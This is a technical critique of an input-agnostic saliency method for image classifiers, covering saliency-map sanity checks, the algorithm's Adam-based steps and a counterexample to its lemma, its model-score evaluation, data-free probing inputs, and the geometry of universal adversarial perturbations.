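Akhtar and Jalwana justify the 2023 method with an objection to saliency maps of single images. In their Proposition 1, they claim that such a map may explain an ideal classifier instead of the real one. Their example is a panda on a chair and a queen on a throne, photographed so that the outlines are similar. The classifier processes the two pictures very differently, but a saliency method may highlight the same region in both. They call this "weak dependence" on the classifier. They also argue that a saliency method takes the label as given and looks for the pixels that support it. So whatever the real classifier does, a method that depends only weakly on it could return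 the map for a "canonical" classifier, which always gives the correct label a probability close to 1.

The example compares two pictures using only one classifier, so it doesn't establish weak dependence. If the classifier relies on the seated figure in both pictures, the correct maps are similar. Knowing the label isn't a problem either, because choosing a label only selects which of the real classifier's outputs to differentiate. The 2023 method also starts from a chosen label and searches for what supports it.

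Akhtar and Jalwana say they took the idea of weak dependence partly from Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. In that paper, however, the term means weak dependence on the input, which is a desirable property. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the input plus a constant, $w \cdot x + b$. A map depends weakly on the input if, within a region, it depends only on $w$ and $b$. The plain gradient meets this condition because it equals $w$, the classifier's weights for that region, so it still depends on the classifier.

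Integrated gradients does not meet the weak dependence condition. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function equal to $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, the credits are 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking of the inputs reverses even though the same formula applies at both points. Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no saliency map can in general have both weak dependence and completeness, because a map has one number per input component and none for the constant $b$. This limitation of single-image maps is different from the one in Proposition 1.

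In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on the classifier by keeping the picture the same and replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The gradient map changed, and so did the map from Grad-CAM, which combines the activations of a late layer with their gradients. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU, gave nearly the same map even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients fell in between, since the outline of a bird remained visible but the signs of the credits were soon unrelated to the original ones.

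More recent methods can fail too. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that Eigen-CAM uses only a network's activations, which are the same whichever class one asks about. Its map barely changes when the final layer's weights are random. Weak dependence on the classifier is therefore a fault of some single-image methods, but not of the plain gradient, which Akhtar and Jalwana use to build their pictures.

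Even a failed test is not conclusive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that if a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight that object, and both may be right. They trained a network on pairs of pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that maps of pure noise pass the test easily. They also argue that a faithful map should change only partly when only the upper layers are random, because whatever the lower layers ignore, such as the surface of a lake, can't affect the output.

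Akhtar and Jalwana observe that sharper maps fail these tests more often, and believe that Proposition 1 explains why. Their earlier paper *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) contains a simpler explanation. It noted that a network's early layers are not sensitive to the class, so methods have to rely on the coarse maps of deeper layers, and trying to sharpen these maps can make the methods fail. The paper also presents CAMERAS, a single-image method, as both sharp and able to pass the tests, which is hard to reconcile with a general objection to single-image methods. The search for planted triggers is a better reason for wanting a class estimate, and it doesn't depend on Proposition 1.

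### The 2023 algorithm

The algorithm starts with a black image as its pattern $\nu$, so at first it changes nothing. Each of the 650 iterations has seven steps:

1. Draw 128 inputs $x_i$ from the probing set, subtract $\nu$ from each, and clip the results to the valid range of pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the target class at each altered input, and take the mean, $g$.
3. Update two running averages, $m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g$ and $s \leftarrow 0.999\,s + 0.001\,g^2$, where the square applies to each pixel value separately.
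4. Compute the step $v = \hat m / \sqrt{\hat s}$. The hats stand for a correction that makes up for starting both averages at zero.
5. Try out a step of length 1 in each direction by subtracting $\nu + v/\lVert v \rVert$ and then $\nu - v/\lVert v \rVert$ from the inputs.
6. If the first trial does at least as well at getting the target class, add $v$ to $\nu$. Otherwise, subtract $v$.
7. If $\nu$ is now longer than 30, scale it down to 30.

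In later iterations, the gradients are computed on inputs that already contain the pattern. Inputs that the classifier now assigns to the target class have little influence on further changes to the pattern, and most of the influence comes from inputs not yet classified that way. The result therefore differs from a gradient averaged over a fixed probing distribution, because the inputs change with the pattern.

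Steps 3 and 4 come from Adam, a popular optimiser for training networks. At the first iteration the corrected averages are $g$ and $g^2$, so $v$ is the sign of each component. With the four-pixel classifier, the loss gradient for cat of (1.3, 1.8, 2.0, −2.0) would become (1, 1, 1, −1). In later iterations, a component that stays constant still contributes a step of size 1, whether it is large or tiny, while one that keeps changing sign contributes less. A strong pixel in the final picture may therefore be one whose gradient was small but steady, so one can't read the picture as a map of how much each pixel matters.

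Adam normally multiplies $v$ by a small learning rate, but the published algorithm has none. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a first step of 1 or −1 in each of the 150,528 components has a length of 388. Step 7 shrinks it to 30, which leaves changes of about 0.08 per component. Later steps would also be long. Even if the gradients were pure noise from one batch to the next, $v$ would have a length of about 89, three times the limit for the entire pattern. As published, the algorithm therefore mostly overwrites the pattern at each iteration, and gradients accumulate mainly in $m$, which has an effective memory of about ten iterations. The code may well include a learning rate that the paper leaves out. Anyone reproducing the pictures would need to know, because with a small learning rate the pattern would average over many more iterations.

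Akhtar and Jalwana credit the limit in step 7 with producing coherent shapes, since without it a few influential components could do all the work. After 650 iterations, they refine the pattern by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_t(x - \nu)\right] + \lambda\, \nu \odot (1 - \Xi)$$

with λ = 50, for 150 iterations. The grid $\Xi$ holds the activations that the pattern itself produces in the convolutional layers, enlarged to the size of the image and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the pattern effective, and the second is supposed to suppress it where activations are weak. As printed, the second term is a whole grid of numbers, although a quantity to be minimised must be a single number. Adding up the grid wouldn't work, because large negative values would make the total smaller. The intended formula probably uses absolute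 values or squares.

The refined pattern then becomes the starting point for another 650 iterations and a second refinement. Akhtar and Jalwana stress that the entire signal comes from the classifier and that the only outside operation is the enlargement of $\Xi$. This is an advantage over methods that use an image generator. But the activations in $\Xi$ are not specific to the target class, for the same reason that Eigen-CAM is insensitive to it. The refinement makes the picture clearer by favouring parts of the pattern that activate the convolutional layers for any reason and removing parts the gradients added, which may have helped to lower the loss.

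### Is the picture a negative?

The gradient of the loss points in the direction that makes the target class less likely. The algorithm adds this gradient to the pattern, then subtracts the pattern from the inputs. The subtraction moves the inputs towards the target class, as intended, but the pattern itself points away from that class.

For the four-pixel classifier, the pattern for cat would start as (1, 1, 1, −1). Subtracting it darkens the first three pixels and brightens the fourth, as it should, because the fourth pixel has by far the largest weight for cat. But displaying the pattern on a grey background would show three light pixels and a dark one. With a real photograph, this reversal would preserve edges and outlines but swap light and dark and turn colours into their complements, so a cardinal's red crest would look cyan.

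Akhtar and Jalwana don't state whether they reverse the pattern before displaying it, or how they convert its negative values into colours. In the 2021 work on attacks, Akhtar and colleagues said they subtract the pattern. To display it, they multiplied it by 10, added 128 and clipped the result to between 0 and 255, but they didn't mention reversing it. The outlines in the 2023 pictures are therefore safer to interpret than the colours or brightness.

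The refinement ends by clipping the pattern. If this means clipping to the range of valid pixel values, from 0 to 1, all negative values become zero. The second round would then start with a pattern that can only darken the inputs, and half of what the first round found would be lost.

### Lemma 1 and the flipped step

Akhtar and Jalwana base the algorithm on their claim (Lemma 1) that the probability of the target class, over inputs drawn from a distribution, increases in the direction opposite to the mean loss gradient. The single-input version, which Akhtar and colleagues published in 2021, is correct because the loss is minus the log-probability.

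For many inputs, this reasoning supports a weaker conclusion. Let $u$ be the mean gradient of the log-probability. A small step of size ε along $u$ changes the two averages at these rates:

$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\log P] = \lVert u \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[P] = \mathbb{E}[P\, \nabla \log P] \cdot u$$

The first rate is never negative, so the mean log-probability rises unless $u$ is zero. The second rate weights each input by its probability and can have either sign. It can be negative even with only two inputs and one direction of change.

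| | Input A | Input B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target class | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 |
| Gradient of the log-probability | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Probability after a step of +0.1 | 0.814 | 0.012 | 0.413 |
| Probability after a step of −0.1 | 0.995 | 0.008 | 0.501 |

The mean gradient is positive, so the step given by the lemma is positive too. This step raises the mean log-probability by 0.05 but lowers the mean probability from 0.455 to 0.413. The probability for input B rises by more than a fifth, but it started near zero, so the gain is smaller than the loss on input A. A two-class network can have gradients like these if the difference between its class scores has a slope of −10 at A and about 2 at B.

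The lemma holds when the inputs have similar probabilities or when their gradients broadly agree. The method doesn't need the lemma, because mean log-probability is a sensible quantity to maximise. It heavily penalises a pattern that leaves some inputs with almost no chance of reaching the target class. The lemma still matters because Akhtar and Jalwana state their goal in terms of probability, and because the algorithm's step differs from the lemma's in other ways too. The algorithm takes a long step and follows a rescaled running average instead of the current mean gradient.

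Testing the flipped direction corrects this in the example, where a negative step gives a mean probability of 0.501 and the algorithm would choose it, but it isn't guaranteed to work in general. The test compares the two steps only with each other, so if the mean probability is already at a peak, the algorithm still takes whichever step lowers it less. The test also uses steps of length 1, while the step that follows is tens or hundreds of times longer before the pattern is scaled down, and a direction that helps over a short distance can easily hurt over a long one. (In the 2020 version, the trial step had a largest component of 1, which makes it identical to the real step at the first iteration.) Finally, the test uses the same 128 inputs as the gradient, so it can't show that the batch is unrepresentative.

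Flipping also has a drawback when the two averages disagree. In the example, it moves the pattern towards what suits input A, which the classifier already assigns to the target class, and away from what would have moved B into that class. The final picture therefore mixes steps that lower the mean loss with steps that raise it.

The researchers' reasons for the test have changed. In 2020, Jalwana and colleagues used it to keep random batches from misdirecting the search and to get more varied patterns. In 2021, variety was the main reason. In 2023, Akhtar and Jalwana write only that it helped in their experiments.

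### How good are the pictures?

Akhtar and Jalwana picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten pictures of each class for VGG-16 and another ten for ResNet-50. One picture took about 19 minutes for VGG-16 and 14 for ResNet-50 on a single high-end graphics card. At that rate, making one picture for each of VGG-16's 1,000 classes, perhaps to look for a planted trigger, would take about 13 days.

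To evaluate the pictures, they introduced the model-score, an adaptation of the Inception score that researchers use to rate image generators. A "target" classifier looks at the pictures made from a "source" classifier and returns a probability for each class. The score compares its answer for each picture, $P_{\text{picture}}$, with its average answer over all the pictures, $P_{\text{mean}}$:

$$M = \frac{1}{L} \exp\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{picture}} \,\|\, P_{\text{mean}}\right)\right]\right)$$

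KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and $L$ is the number of classes, here ten. If the target classifier gives the same output for every picture, the divergence is zero and the score is 0.1. If it assigns every picture to a single class with probability 1, and each class equally often, the divergence is the logarithm of 10 and the score is 1.

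| Source of the pictures | Judged by VGG-16 | Judged by ResNet-50 | Judged by DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Suppose a classifier gives every picture the same probability for its intended class and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a probability of about 99.9%, and a score of 0.70 to about 94%.

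The two scores of 0.99 mainly show that the search succeeded, because the algorithm runs for 1,300 iterations looking for whatever makes the source classifier choose the class. Akhtar and Jalwana take the scores as proof that the pictures reflect the classifier's understanding with high fidelity, but a pattern can make a classifier choose a class without being meaningful. In their 2021 attacks, Akhtar and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 15 on a scale of 255, so that the changes were hard to see. VGG-16 still assigned an average of 80.6% of unseen test pictures to the intended wrong class, for example ostriches to zebra.

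The scores of 0.69 to 0.94 on other classifiers are better evidence because the algorithm had no access to those classifiers. They make it unlikely that the pictures consist mostly of one network's quirks. But the shared patterns may not be the ones people can see, since the nearly invisible changes Nakkiran made in the standard way often fooled a new classifier too. Akhtar and Jalwana report no ratings by human viewers.

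Scoring against only ten classes also makes the task much easier. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes is given a picture of a castle and assigns a probability of 2% to "castle", 0.01% to each of the other nine test classes, and the rest to palaces, churches and so on. Keeping only the ten test classes and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 raises "castle" to 96%. Ten classes chosen at random from 1,000 will rarely include similar ones, so the score can't show whether a picture captures what distinguishes a castle from a palace.

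The formula may not measure whether the answers are correct. The Inception score rewards confident and varied answers, regardless of the true labels. If the model-score works the same way, a classifier that mistook every castle for a jellyfish and vice versa would still get a perfect score. Akhtar and Jalwana define their probabilities as those of predicting the correct class, but the divergence requires a full distribution over the classes, and they don't explain how they combine the two.

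The biggest gap is that Akhtar and Jalwana give no model-score for real photographs of the ten classes, for pictures made by another method, or for their own pictures without the refinement, so readers cannot tell whether their score of 0.71 is impressive. In the 2021 work, Akhtar and colleagues did compare their method with an earlier one by Santurkar and colleagues, although for a different task. They generated 1,000 images with a robust classifier, one trained so that small worst-case changes to the input do not change its output. The classifier's average confidence was 0.79 for these images and 0.71 for images made by the earlier method. Again, the classifier used to score the images had also guided the search, and the probing inputs were random images modelled on real pictures of the target class.

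## How much data does a "data-free" estimate use?

In this literature, "data-free" usually means only that a method doesn't use the images that trained the classifier. The method still has to compute gradients at some inputs, and those inputs can add information of their own. Many kinds of input are possible, and the table lists them in order of their similarity to the training images.

| Probing inputs | What they share with the training images |
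|---|---|
| White noise | Image size and range of pixel values |
| Structured noise | Statistics of whatever images its designers fitted it to |
| Proxy images from an unrelated collection | The general look of photographs, and some of the same objects |
| Images from the same collection, without the target class | Everything except the target class |
| Training images | Everything |

A classifier always contains information about its training data. Many networks store averages of their activations from training, which some inversion methods use. This section covers only the information that the probing inputs add.

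### White noise

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, began with the least informative inputs, white noise. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST (28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits) to 99.2% test accuracy. They fed it one million white-noise images, sorted these by the digit the network output, and averaged each group. The averages are called classification images. If the noise is Gaussian, they estimate an averaged gradient by Stein's identity.

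The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, and faint digits appeared with as few as 10,000 noise images. When Borji and Lin fed the ten averages back to the network, it classified every one as the intended digit except the 8, which it classified as a 2.

Borji and Lin tested how much information the averages contained by using them as templates. They multiplied each template by a test image, pixel by pixel, added up the products and chose the digit whose template gave the highest total. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

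| Templates | Test digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Mean training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier, like the four-pixel one. Its noise averages did not look like digits, yet they classified almost twice as many test digits correctly as the recognisable averages did. Borji and Lin suggest that the recognisable averages may show that convolutional networks extract features as human vision does. The comparison is a reason for caution, because a template's readability to people was a poor guide to how well it predicted the labels.

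A template's accuracy doesn't measure how well it describes the classifier. A single template per digit can't reproduce a network with several layers, so even a perfect averaged gradient might classify badly. Used as templates, the mean training images had an accuracy of 63.1%, although they were made without any classifier.

Logistic regression allows a better test because its weights are known. The noise averages should approach differences between its rows of weights, but they performed much worse than the weights. Rare classes may explain part of the gap. The average for a class equals the averaged gradient of its probability divided by how often the classifier outputs that class. A digit that the classifier seldom outputs for noise therefore gets a high-contrast template made from few images, which can score highest too often. The convolutional network had the same problem, since it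 classified most of the noise as 8.

Borji and Lin also tested the templates against the network's outputs instead of the labels. When they added a template to real digits, the network output the template's class 21% of the time at one strength, compared with 10% by chance. Adding the mean image of a digit at the same strength made the network output that digit almost every time, but the change to the image was obvious.

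White noise produced nothing recognisable on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Borji and Lin think the reason may be that objects in photographs are not centred and aligned, as MNIST digits are. The mean training images are blurry for the same reason. Used as templates, the mean images classified only 28.7% of test pictures correctly, and the averages from one million noise images came close, at 23.7%.

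### Structured noise

Noise that resembles images can reduce the number of trials needed. Borji and Lin described each of the 60,000 MNIST training images as a combination of 960 Gabor wavelets (small striped patches). They found 250 components that accounted for 96.1% of the variation in these descriptions, and mixed the components at random to make new noise. With one million such images, the accuracy of the templates rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. The same procedure on CIFAR-10 gave an accuracy of 21.7%, slightly lower than with white noise.

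Borji and Lin fitted this noise to the training images, so it is not data-free, although they didn't need the labels. They also trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, for just two passes through MNIST. Random images from these networks contained hints of digits, and about 100 such images were enough for a classification image.

When the inputs have this much structure, the picture may come from them rather than from the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises threes only by a small gap on the left. If the inputs are faint digits, the ones it labels "3" will mostly be faint threes, and their average will look like a complete 3. An average of gradients is less prone to this problem because it combines the classifier's responses instead of the inputs.

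For ImageNet, Borji and Lin used noise modelled on photographs from CIFAR-10, an unrelated collection. They fed one million of these noise images to each of seven trained networks. The templates from ResNet-152 correctly classified 90 of the 50,000 validation images (0.18%), while guessing would get 50 on average. ResNet-152 assigned no noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes. Five of the other six networks each assigned none to at least 922 classes, and two of these five put all one million images in a single class.

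### Why did noise fail on ImageNet?

The number of pixels and the number of noise images explain part of the failure. Suppose that a classifier outputs a class whenever white noise matches a certain pattern closely enough, and that all classes are equally common. The average of the $n$ noise images in a class is then the pattern plus some leftover noise. In units of the noise's standard deviation, the pattern part has length $s = \varphi(t)/p$. Here $p$ is the class's share of the images, $t$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$, and $\varphi$ is the normal density. With $d$ pixel values, the leftover noise has a squared length of about $d/n$. The cosine similarity between the average and the true pattern is therefore about

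$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2 + d/n}}$$

For one million noise images in total, this gives the following values.

| Classifier | Pixel values | Noise images per class | Similarity to the true pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 100,000 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 100,000 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 1,000 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.26 |

At full size, one million noise images are far too few, and a similarity of 0.9 would take about 57 million. Borji and Lin used images of 32 by 32 pixels to save computing time. At that size, one million would have been enough for a fair estimate if the networks had spread them evenly over the classes. But the networks put nearly all of them in a few classes, which was the greater problem. A class that the classifier never outputs has no images to average, and adding more noise helps only if the classifier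 eventually assigns some of it to that class. The small image size probably worsened this problem, since the networks had learned from images of 224 by 224 pixels.

Noise works much better for small parts of a network. A unit in the first layer of the MNIST network receives only 25 pixels, and Borji and Lin report that the filters they recovered from noise were the same as the trained weights.

Averaging gradients avoids the problem of empty classes, because every input has a gradient for every class score, whichever class the network outputs. Inactive detectors are still a problem, since noise may rarely activate the units that respond to castles.

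### Photographs as background

Natural photographs activate far more of a network's detectors. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) studied whether the photographs have to come from the training set in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They tested targeted universal perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

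They first measured which of two inputs dominates when the two are added together. A classifier with 1,000 classes gives 1,000 scores each for a photograph, a pattern and their sum. If the scores for the sum correlate strongly with those for the pattern and weakly with those for the photograph, the pattern dominates.

To check this measure, they added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 pairs and fed the sums to VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. In 445 cases, VGG-19 gave the sum the label of one of its two photographs, and the correlations correctly indicated which one 96% of the time. In the other 555, it gave the sum a third label, and the two correlations were closer together.

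The next table gives the correlations for a photograph of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot, from *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples* (2020).

| Added to the photograph | Correlation of the sum with the photograph | Correlation of the sum with what was added | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | Lorikeet |
| Sea-lion pattern made for this photograph | 0.62 | 0.25 | Sea lion |
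| Universal sea-lion pattern | 0.06 | 0.95 | Sea lion |

When the universal pattern was added, the photograph influenced the classifier's output about as little as noise normally does. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features and that images behave like noise to them. There are exceptions, such as a photograph of a pineapple that VGG-19 still classified as a pineapple after they added the sea-lion pattern. But if the photograph matters so little, almost any photograph should work for making the pattern.

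### Do proxy images work as well as training images?

To make a pattern for class $t$, Zhang and colleagues averaged gradients over small batches of photographs and updated the pattern 1,000 times with Adam. They lowered the quantity

$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} S_i - S_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $\kappa$ was 10 and the scores are those of the photograph with the pattern added. Once the target class leads by 10 points, the photograph stops contributing. They used the rivals' scores only to measure this lead and did not differentiate them, so each step follows the averaged gradient of the target's own score. For the class "sea lion" on VGG-16, this succeeded on 82.8% of test images, compared with 75.9% for the cross-entropy loss. On AlexNet, an older network, the cross-entropy loss did better, by 55.4% to 49.4%.

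They then compared the ImageNet training set with COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday objects, and Places365, which contains scenes. The table shows how many ImageNet test images the classifier assigned to the chosen class, averaged over eight classes.

| Photographs used | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training set | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
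| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| Pascal VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Most of the differences are small, but the averages hide some larger ones. For the class "fig" on VGG-19, the success rate was 74.4% with ImageNet photographs, 76.5% with Pascal VOC and only 24.3% with Places365. This class accounts for most of the gap between ImageNet and Places365 on VGG-19. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the proxies did slightly worse than the original data for some networks and slightly better for others.

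Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of photographs for VGG-16.

| Number of photographs | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| All | 82.6% | 83.5% |

Training images are therefore much more useful than proxies when only a few images are available, but no more useful when there are 1,000. Someone who has downloaded a classifier of everyday photographs can use unrelated photographs instead of its training images, because 1,000 of them are easy to find.

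Although photographs behave like noise towards a finished pattern, neither Gaussian noise nor a plain white background could replace them in making one. On VGG-19, patterns made on noise succeeded on 0.0% of test images, and patterns made on white succeeded on 0.1%. When Zhang and colleagues fed in the patterns alone, the network classified the one made on white as a sea lion and the one made on noise as a zebra, perhaps because it had stripes.

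The white background failed for a different reason. The pattern looked similar to those made with photographs, and the network recognised it, but because it was made without other objects in the image, it was too weak to override them. That makes it useless as an attack, but it may still be useful as a class estimate. If the goal is to see which features the classifier associates with sea lions, it may not matter whether the pattern would override a photograph of a parrot.

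Proxy photographs could also add their own shapes to the pattern, but results on other networks suggest that this effect was small. Zhang and colleagues used COCO photographs to make a sea-lion pattern for VGG-16. It succeeded on 82.9% of images with VGG-16, 13.7% with VGG-19 and at most 0.03% with the other three networks, although all five had learned from ImageNet. If the photographs had supplied the sea-lion features, the pattern should have worked on the other networks too.

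These experiments used photographs to probe classifiers of photographs, so they leave open whether COCO would work for hospital scans, which look very different. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports that Naseer and colleagues fooled ImageNet classifiers with perturbations learned from paintings, cartoons or medical images. This is encouraging, but a perturbation can fool a classifier without containing features of any particular class.

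### Universal perturbations without real images

Several methods make universal perturbations without photographs. Most are designed only to change the classifier's answer. Fast Feature Fool (Mopuri and colleagues, 2017) searches for a pattern that produces the strongest possible activations in every layer, so that the network can no longer extract useful features from the photograph underneath. In 2018, Mopuri and colleagues replaced photographs with "class impressions". They started from noise and adjusted it until the classifier was confident of a chosen class, then trained a generator to make patterns that fooled the classifier on the resulting images. More recently, Zhang and colleagues have used artificial jigsaw images in place of a proxy collection of photographs.

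The survey compares how often these perturbations changed the classifier's answer.

| Inputs used to make the perturbation | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Fast Feature Fool) | 47.1% | not given |
| Class impressions | 71.6% | 60.7% |
| Jigsaw images | 89.5% | 65.4% |
| COCO photographs | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet training images | 97.4% | 90.2% |

The methods differ in more than their inputs, so success rises with realism less neatly than the table suggests. But the jigsaw and ImageNet rows use the same method, and replacing jigsaws with real images raised success by 7.9 points on VGG-16 and 24.8 on ResNet-152. *Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) lists another direct comparison, in which a later method by Mopuri and colleagues changed 45.5% of VGG-16's answers without any images and 77.8% with unlabelled ones.

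Ye and colleagues separate "data-free" methods, which use no images, from "label-free" ones, which use images without labels. By this stricter standard, the proxy method of Zhang and colleagues is label-free. The distinction is useful because only label-free methods require the user to supply images, and the images appear to affect the results.

Ye and colleagues' own method uses no labels or target class. It searches for a pattern that the classifier scores nearly the same alone as when added to any photograph. The classifier assigns the finished pattern, and most photographs containing it, to a single class. Ye and colleagues describe such patterns as independent of data and specific to the network, but in their VGG-16 results, the class depended on the images they used.

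| Images used | Class of the VGG-16 pattern | Test images assigned to that class |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Sock | 84.1% |
| COCO | Church | 85.2% |
| Images from a generator | Brain coral | 85.8% |

For VGG-19, the search found an iguana pattern with both collections of photographs and a spider monkey pattern with the generated images. All these patterns work, but the probing images influenced which one the search found. Choosing the class in advance reduces this influence, but if a classifier responds to several patterns for one class, the probing images could still affect which one appears.

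The generated images came from BigGAN, an image generator whose standard version was trained on ImageNet. Ye and colleagues count these images as proxy data, although the generator was trained on the same images as the classifiers.

### What did input-agnostic saliency mapping use?

The three papers that led to input-agnostic saliency mapping used different inputs, or described them differently. In 2020, Jalwana and colleagues used 256 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet's validation set. The classifiers had not been trained on these photographs, so the method is data-free in the narrow sense that it uses no training images. But the validation images come from the same collection as the training images and show the same 1,000 classes, and someone without access to the training set will often have no validation set either. The 2020 method is better described as using unlabelled images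 from the classifier's domain.

A random draw can also include the target class. The validation set has 50 images per class, so the chance that 256 images include at least one castle is about 23%. One castle among 256 would have little effect on the average gradient unless it were the seed.

In 2021, Akhtar and colleagues never sampled images from the target class. If that class is "castle", any castle features in the pattern must have come from the classifier and not from photographs labelled "castle". The method still depends on data, because leaving a class out requires labels, and the remaining images may include palaces and churches, which share many features with castles.

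The claim doesn't extend to the images that Akhtar and colleagues generated with a robust classifier. For these, they took real pictures of the target class, reduced them to a quarter of their size, and calculated the mean and covariance of the pixels. They then drew 256 random images from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance. The inputs therefore contained a blurred average of the class before the classifier was used. On MNIST, such averages were enough to classify 63.1% of the digits correctly.

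The 2023 paper is the hardest to classify. Akhtar and Jalwana say in the abstract that they accumulate gradients over an "unrestricted data distribution", but they formally define it as the distribution the classifier learned from, and in the conclusion they call it the "training distribution". They don't say which images they sampled. They also object to earlier methods that extract general features from a dataset, because they say this biases the explanation towards that dataset. If their own 128 images per iteration came from ImageNet, the same objection applies to their method, though less strongly, because they use the images only as places to compute gradients.

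Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that unrelated photographs might have worked about as well. Akhtar and Jalwana could test this by making the same pictures with images from Places365 and comparing the shapes. Until they do, "input-agnostic" can only mean that their pictures don't explain any single input, and their reported results don't support calling the method data-free.

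## What geometric properties do the estimates have?

A single pattern can push many different photographs into one class only if the classifier responds to it similarly on all of them. Researchers have looked for the cause of this similarity in the shape of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score.

### Directions that photographs share

The shortest way for an image to change class is to move at right angles to the nearest boundary, along the boundary's normal. For a linear classifier with two classes, the normal is the same everywhere, so one step can move all the images of one class across the boundary, but the same step moves images of the other class further from it. A targeted perturbation avoids this problem because it only has to move images into one class.

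Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, checked how closely a deep network resembles this simple case. For each of many validation images, they found the smallest change that altered the answer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. This change points along the normal. They scaled the normals to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular values, which measure how the columns spread over different directions. Identical columns would give a single nonzero value, and random columns give values that decline slowly. CaffeNet's values fell much faster than those of random vectors, so its normals lie mostly in relatively few directions. (The squared values are the eigenvalues of the summed outer products of the normals, which makes this a relative of the average gradient outer product.)

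They then mixed the first 100 singular vectors at random into a pattern with a length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image. The pattern changed CaffeNet's answer for nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same length. An algorithm that searched for a good direction reached 85%.

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes a similar test on MNIST, where random patterns from only five directions changed 36% of the answers. For a robust classifier, the singular values fell more slowly and such patterns changed only 1.7% of the answers. The slower fall is evidence that the robust classifier's normals have less in common. The 1.7% figure is weak evidence about the normals, because a robust classifier resists small changes in any direction.

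Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues later proved, in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), that short universal patterns exist if the boundaries near the images are flat and their normals lie in a space of few dimensions. If that space has $m$ dimensions, a pattern about $\sqrt{m}$ times as long as the distance to the boundary can change most answers, provided one may either add it to or subtract it from each image. This is because a random direction in $m$ dimensions has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{m}$ along any given normal. Noise spread over all $d$ pixel values has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the distance to the boundary. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the normals are differences between rows of weights and span at most 999 dimensions, so $\sqrt{m}$ is at most about 32, while $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image.

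In deep networks, however, the normals usually span more dimensions than there are classes, so the flat model doesn't fully explain why such short patterns work.

### Curved boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the rest to curvature. An image that moves parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, but if the boundary bends around the image, a sideways move will cross it. Suppose an image lies 1 unit inside the edge of a circular region of radius 5. If it moves at right angles to the shortest way out, it leaves the region after $\sqrt{5^2 - 4^2} = 3$ units in either direction. If the boundaries near many images bend in the same directions, one pattern can move all of them out of their regions.

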